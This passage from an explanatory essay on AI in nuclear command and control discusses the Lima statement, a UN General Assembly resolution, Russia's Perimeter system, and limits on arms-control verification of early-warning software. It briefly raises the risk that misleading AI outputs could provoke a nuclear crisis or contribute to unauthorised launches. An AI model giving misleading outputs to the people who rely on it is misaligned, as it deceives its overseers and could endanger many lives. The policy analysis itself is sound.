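These ideas address a danger that the Lima statement doesn't cover, which is that a machine could provoke a nuclear crisis even if no one gave it authority over nuclear weapons. A hotline would help only if someone answered it, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

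The UN General Assembly resolution of late 2025 went further than Biden and Xi by covering nuclear command systems. It warns that misleading AI outputs could contribute to the accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. CounterPunch quotes the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists calling the resolution "a major steppingstone" because it moves the debate beyond the final launch decision. This wider scope comes much closer to Shanahan's concern, but the resolution is not binding.

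Russia took no part in the Lima statement, although Dean's invitation was also addressed to Moscow. Its current position is unclear, but it has more at stake than the United States or China because Russian commanders have said that Perimeter remains in service. *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk interview, includes the argument that the United States doesn't need an automated nuclear chain of command but Russia does. Russia relies more on land-based missiles than the United States and has weaker satellite warning, so its leaders have more reason to fear losing their forces or communications in a first strike. A promise of human control would therefore be harder for Russia to make than it was for the United States or China, and it would also mean more.

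The wider diplomatic climate is poor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 with no replacement, and that the year's review conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without consensus. Even so, the paper suggests that states may find it easier to agree on AI in nuclear systems than on either AI or nuclear weapons separately. The promise in Lima supports this view, since China made it while rapidly expanding its nuclear arsenal.

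Extending the promise to early warning would be much harder. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024) recommends that the nuclear-weapon states agree to a moratorium on integrating high-risk AI models. They would have to decide which models count as high-risk and trust one another to leave them out. Inspectors can count missile silos, but no government is likely to let a rival examine the software in its warning centres. For this reason, Lin considers agreements on nuclear AI unlikely in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*. Governments could still tell one another how they test such software and what officers must check before they pass on a warning, which would reveal far less than sharing the code.
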